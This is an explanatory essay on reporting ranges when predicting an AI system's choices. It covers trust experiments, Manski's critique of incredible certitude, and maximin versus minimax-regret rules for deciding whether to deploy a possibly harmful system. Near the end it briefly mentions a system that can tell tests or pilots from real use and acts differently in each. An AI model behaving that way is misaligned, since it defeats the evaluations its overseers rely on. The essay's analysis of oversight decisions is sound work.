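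In an experiment with 1,200 people, van der Bles and colleagues compared several ways of describing a fall in unemployment. Readers who saw "116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)" trusted the number as much as readers who saw 116,000 alone, but giving only the range lowered trust by about half a point on the 7-point scale. The researchers therefore recommend giving a central estimate with the range. An identified set has no central estimate, and adding the midpoint would gain trust with a number the data don't support. An honest alternative might be to add a point along with the assumption behind it, such as "−0.4 to 0.8, or 0.5 if the AI believes there is no hidden cause". Researchers would need to test whether this keeps readers' trust.

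In an experiment with 877 people, halving or doubling the width of the range made no significant difference to how uncertain the number seemed. A report should therefore spell out what the width implies, for example that the observer can't rule out either treatment. All these ranges described facts about the past or present, and the researchers caution that people may find uncertainty about the future harder to deal with.

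People given a range also make their own assumptions about which values within it are more likely. These assumptions varied substantially from person to person in three studies reported in *At Home on the Range?* (Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory, 2015). In *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, people who were good with numbers made more accurate estimates overall but were more inclined to treat all values in a range as about equally likely.

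The data do not support any particular distribution of probability within an identified set. If all gaps between −0.4 and 0.8 were equally likely, the AI would have a 67% chance of preferring treatment 1. If they followed a bell curve with 95% of its probability inside the interval, the chance would be 74%. A developer hoping to sell the system might put most of the probability near 0.8, while a critic might put it near −0.4.

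*Seeing what you want to see* found this kind of wishful reading in two studies. People's motives and worldviews affected the distribution they imagined, even after allowing for their skill with numbers. The effect was weaker when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear. A report on an identified set should therefore state that the set does not show which of its values are more likely.

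### Incredible certitude

Many official forecasts come without any range. *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (Manski, 2018) uses "incredible certitude" to mean reporting exact predictions based on unsupported assumptions and limited data. One of its main examples is the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates how proposed US laws would affect the federal budget. In March 2010, the CBO and a congressional tax committee predicted that the Obamacare health-care reform and a companion act would together reduce deficits by $138 billion over ten years. In March 2017, they predicted that a bill to repeal part of the reform would reduce deficits by $337 billion over ten years.

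These are predictions about agents under a shift, because the cost of a health-care law depends on how insurers, employers, doctors and patients respond to new rules. The 2017 letter acknowledged that these responses were hard to predict and the estimates uncertain, but it gave no range. Manski quotes a 1996 remark by the economist Alan Auerbach that forecasts of the effects of tax changes are often so uncertain that an analyst could honestly report a number twice or half as large. For the 2010 figure, that would give a range of $69 billion to $276 billion.

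Manski proposes that the CBO publish a low and a high score for each bill. He suggests, as one option, choosing them so that the outcome has a 10% chance of falling below the low score and a 10% chance of exceeding the high score. That would require a probability distribution over outcomes. If the CBO doesn't have one it believes, it could instead report the lowest and highest effects that its assumptions allow.

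Some related habits that Manski describes are easy to fall into when predicting an AI. One is "wishful extrapolation", which means extending a result to new circumstances on untenable assumptions. An example is predicting that the medical AI will choose treatment 1 for the new patients because it did so for the old ones. Another is "dueling certitudes", which are contradictory predictions from different assumptions. Two observers would produce them if they picked different valid models and one reported a gap of 0.6 as fact while the other reported −0.4.

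### Does a decision-maker need one number?

When Manski presented early work on bounds at a conference in 1988, the econometrician Jerry Hausman objected: "You can't give the client a bound. The client needs a point." A former director of the Congressional Budget Office told Manski in 2010 that Congress would be highly displeased if the office expressed uncertainty in its official predictions.

Manski knows of no systematic defence of this position, so he constructs three arguments for it. The first is that the public can't cope with uncertainty. He replies that people vary widely in how they deal with it, and the experiments on trust support him. The second is that a single number saves effort, since it is easier to find the best option for one possible future than to weigh up several. He accepts this but points out that the decision may be worse if the number isn't credible. The third is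 that a shared number helps people coordinate. For example, a legislature can debate a bill more easily if everybody uses the same estimate of its cost. He objects on much the same grounds, although he allows that certitude may have practical appeal in limited contexts.

Some procedures require a single number. Manski (2014) suggests that if the Congressional Budget Office needs one for accounting, it can publish an interval and use a fixed convention to choose a point inside it. Everyone can then use that number without having to believe it is the correct forecast.

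Researchers also justify a single answer on the grounds that it is the simplest explanation that fits the data. The economist Milton Friedman wrote in 1953 that choosing among explanations that fit the data must be partly arbitrary, but he recommended simplicity as one criterion. Manski objects that nobody has shown that choosing the simplest explanation leads to good decisions. In the medical example, a model without a hidden cause might seem simplest to an observer, but it is false. The argument for simplicity is better when the observer is predicting a trained system. If training tends to produce simple world models, the AI may have a simple model even when that model is wrong. The observer would need evidence that training has this tendency.

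Averaging the valid models is no safer. Several dozen groups run climate models, and most methods for using them together produce one projection, partly because modellers think policy-makers need one. Modellers have also found that the average matches the past climate better than individual models do on average. Manski points out that for common measures of error this may follow from algebra alone. Suppose the true value is 3 and two models predict 1 and 3. Their squared errors are 4 and 0, which average 2. Their average prediction is 2, and its squared error is 1, which is lower than the models' average error but higher than the error of the model that was right.

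### Worst loss and worst regret

A decision-maker can reach one decision without first reducing the set to one number. Suppose an operator is deciding whether to deploy a system that will take either a safe action or a harmful one, and the observer can't rule out either. Deploying the system causes no loss if it takes the safe action and a loss of 10 if it takes the harmful one. Withholding it causes a loss of 6 either way, because people go without the service.

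The regret of a choice is its cost minus the lowest cost the operator could have achieved by knowing what the system would do.

| Choice | Cost if safe | Cost if harmful | Worst cost | Regret if safe | Regret if harmful | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Withhold | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

An operator who minimises the worst possible loss withholds the system, while one who minimises the worst possible regret deploys it. Decision theorists call the first rule maximin, because they usually state it as maximising the minimum benefit, and the second minimax regret.

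By minimising the worst-case loss, the operator can promise that the loss won't exceed 6, whatever the system does. This is a strong reason to use the rule when the harm would be irreversible or would fall on people who had no say in the decision. However, under this rule the choice depends only on each option's worst outcome. If withholding led to a loss of 9.9, the operator would still withhold, giving up a possible reduction of 9.9 to avoid a possible extra loss of 0.1.

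Minimax regret counts missed benefits as well as harm. Manski recommends it for treatment choice because it measures how much not knowing the truth could worsen a decision. In 2021, he, Sanstad and DeCanio applied it to climate policy, keeping several credible climate models instead of averaging them.

With two options and two possible actions, the rule gives the same answer as assuming that both actions are equally likely. Under that assumption, deploying has an average loss of 5, compared with 6 for the other option. An operator who rejected even odds as unfounded may therefore not want to rely on the rule. If the operator does have a credible probability for the harmful action, deploying has the lower average loss when that probability is below 60%.

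The decision can also depend on an option that nobody chooses. Suppose a second system is available that always takes the opposite action from the first. Deploying it would cause a loss of 10 if the first system is safe and 0 if the first is harmful. The lowest possible loss is now 0 in both cases, so the worst regret is 10 for deploying either system and 6 for withholding both. The operator would have deployed the first system if it were the only one available, but now withholds both.

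A doctor choosing between the two treatments faces a similar decision. For patients on the second drug, the success rate is between 0.4 and 1.0 for treatment 1 and between 0.2 and 0.8 for treatment 0. Treatment 1 has the better worst case. Choosing it could lower the success rate by at most 0.4, compared with 0.8 for treatment 0, so it is also the minimax-regret choice. With two treatments, the minimax-regret choice is always the one whose interval has the higher midpoint. The midpoint is therefore a reasonable basis for the doctor's decision, even though it is a poor forecast of what the AI will choose.

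If the doctor can give different treatments to different patients, Manski's formula for minimising the worst regret assigns two thirds of them to treatment 1 and one third to treatment 0. The worst regret then falls from 0.4 to about 0.27. Minimising the worst outcome would still mean giving everyone treatment 1.

The operator can also deploy the system at some sites and withhold it at others. Deploying at 60% of sites reduces the worst regret from 4 to 2.4. If the system takes the same action everywhere, the operator can learn that action from even a small pilot. If the operator tries the system at 1% of sites and then either deploys it everywhere or withdraws it, the total loss is 0 if the system is safe and 6.04 if it is harmful (0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 6, assuming the pilot sites suffer the full harm). The worst loss is only slightly above that of withholding, and the worst regret is 0.04.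 The pilot is a bad idea if one harmful action could be catastrophic, and it is uninformative if the system can tell that it is in a pilot.

### When the choice of rule doesn't matter

Both rules favour deploying the system if the observer can rule out the harmful action, and withholding it if the observer can rule out the safe one. The rules can also agree when both actions remain possible. With the other losses unchanged, they disagree only when the loss from withholding is between 5 and 10. Below 5, both favour withholding, and above 10, both favour deploying.

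Sometimes the set is a range for how often the system will take the harmful action. The loss from deploying is then 10 times that rate, and deploying breaks even at a rate of 0.6.

| Share of cases with the harmful action | Cost of deploying | Smallest worst cost | Smallest worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.21 | 0 to 2.1 | deploy | deploy |
| 0.30 to 0.70 | 3 to 7 | withhold | deploy |
| 0.58 to 0.61 | 5.8 to 6.1 | withhold | deploy |
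| 0.65 to 0.95 | 6.5 to 9.5 | withhold | withhold |

The range in the first row comes from the earlier example of a system that took a harmful action in 1% of tests and had only a weak cue for telling tests from real use. It is seven times as wide as the range in the third row, but the decision is clear because the whole range lies below 0.6. In the third row the rules disagree, but the choice matters little because the wrong one loses at most 0.2 more than the right one. The second row is the difficult case because a wrong decision could lose up to 3.

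When the ends of a range are estimated from a sample, the operator must also decide how much confidence to require before ruling out an action. Manski and Tetenov argued in 2016 that patients' welfare doesn't justify the usual 5% error rate, because the rate doesn't depend on how much harm an error does. Suppose the operator deploys the system only if the records rule out the harmful action at 95% confidence. If the system would take that action, the operator deploys it by mistake in at most 5% of samples. Each mistake produces a loss 4 greater than withholding would, so the average regret is at most 0.2. If the loss from the harmful action were 1,000, the same 5% error rate could mean an average regret of almost 50, and the operator should require much stronger evidence before deploying.
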